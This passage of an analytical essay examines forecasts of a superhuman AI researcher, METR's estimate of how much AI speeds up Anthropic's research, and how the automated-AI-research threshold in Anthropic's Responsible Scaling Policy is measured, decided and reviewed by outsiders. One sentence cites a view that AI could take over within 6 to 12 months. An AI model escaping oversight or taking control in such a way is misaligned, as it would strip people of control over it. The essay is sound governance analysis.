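Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. All now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

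They used several methods. In the table, research taste means skill at choosing which ideas to pursue.

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researcher uplift exponentially | Staff's own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extend automation levels | Anthropic's chart of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
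| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | Capability scores and uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software improvement runs away | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | METR's estimates | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use evidence from the same company. An error in Anthropic's data or in METR's reading of it could therefore shift several dates together. METR's assessment influenced the group more than any other source, and outsiders cannot see why METR credited AI with most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on METR being right. They also say they published quickly, may have made errors, and have no firm explanation for why their earlier model failed.

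Small differences in the current speed-up also lead to very different forecasts. The group's last method gives a later date if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. As a crude illustration, suppose AI's contribution keeps growing by the same factor every six months. If the speed-up were 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, progress by November 2027 would be almost ten times as fast as it was before AI helped. If the November figure were 1.4, progress would be only 2.6 times as fast.

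Even some people who take the risk seriously thought the update went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

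Other objections concern the inputs. If Tadepalli is right to give AI only 44% of the credit, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.7. METR's results on tasks that need judgment weaken the case for extrapolating research taste linearly. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October suggests that Anthropic may not be typical.

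### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July, the company's models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires both of the following:

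- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best pace sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
- It is plausible that automation is a substantial cause, as opposed to factors such as extra staff or compute, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, so effective compute grew 9-fold. Twice that pace means 81-fold growth in a year, which takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

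Readers could easily have missed that distinction in the February version, which referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April. In July the company specified that the threshold would not count a steady or falling pace of progress, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. In the change log, the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

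Under the July wording, AI could therefore greatly speed up research without triggering the threshold, if slower growth in compute or harder research cancelled the effect. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway AI progress, but it makes the threshold less useful as an early sign that AI has begun to speed up research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first to use the new wording. It covered the company's models as of 15 July and concluded that they had not crossed the threshold, although SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's view that a doubling would be a potential early warning rather than a sign that the danger had already arrived. The danger in question is effective compute growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten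 billion within a year.

The report also shows how a threshold based on a general capability index could miss an important model. Model 2, an internal model, scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, equivalent to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A company could train a model specifically for research with hardly any increase in its score on the general index.

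METR reviewed the report and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speed-up than "less than two".

Anthropic then moved closer to METR's view. According to Cotra, the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the text of the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

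### Applying a line at 2 to an estimate near 2

METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of method.

Whether the company crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. Suppose capabilities now improve by 26.6 points a year. If the fastest earlier pace was 14 points a year, the ratio is 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2, but a pace of 13 points would put it just above. METR compared the past year with an average over nineteen months, some of them slow. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace instead, so its ratio could be lower than METR's.

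The causal part of the test is easier to meet because it requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, which could be true even at Tadepalli's 44%. AI alone does not have to double the pace, though a reader might take "twice as fast because of AI" to mean that. By METR's central figures, the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI alone would have made it 1.7 times. A company could therefore cross the policy's line while truthfully reporting that AI had not doubled its speed.

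More data would only slowly distinguish a company progressing 1.8 times as fast as before from one progressing 2.2 times as fast. If the old pace was 14 points a year, the first would gain 25.2 points a year and the second 30.8. They would take about thirteen months to move six points apart, roughly the distance needed to tell a new record from ordinary scatter. In that time, a company moving at twice the old pace would make more than two years' worth of old-pace progress.

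When estimates are this uncertain, whether they count as a warning depends on who has the burden of proof. An estimate as uncertain as METR's cannot show whether Anthropic is safely below 2 or above it. Anthropic's 2024 policy would treat such a result as a warning, because it required an affirmative case that the company's models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic determines whether its models have crossed the threshold.

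The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. For example, a company could increase its security and outside review once the chance of a doubling passed 25%, and do more at 50%. It could then act without claiming to know whether it had crossed the doubling threshold.

### Who decides, and what outsiders would need

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve the risk reports, then share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests beyond the shareholders'. According to Brinsa, the officer, Sam McCandlish, responded to METR's assessment by saying that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

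Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to stop training models. By then, the company plans to have stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it is clearly ahead of competitors or they all have strong safety measures.

The policy requires outside review when a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. Reviewers would then get an almost unredacted report and could publish their disagreements. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it can determine whether outsiders get to check that decision. The trust can request a review at any time, which partly solves this problem. METR's access in the autumn was voluntary, and Anthropic could refuse individual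 requests.

Reviews also take time. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. The policy promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when staff first use the model.

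Chan and colleagues' metrics and Anthropic's proposal to publish compute allocation would give outsiders some of the information they need to judge the threshold for themselves. To calculate the policy's ratio, outsiders would also need the scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff first used each one. Companies would have to fix the baseline period in advance, because choosing it afterwards could determine the result.
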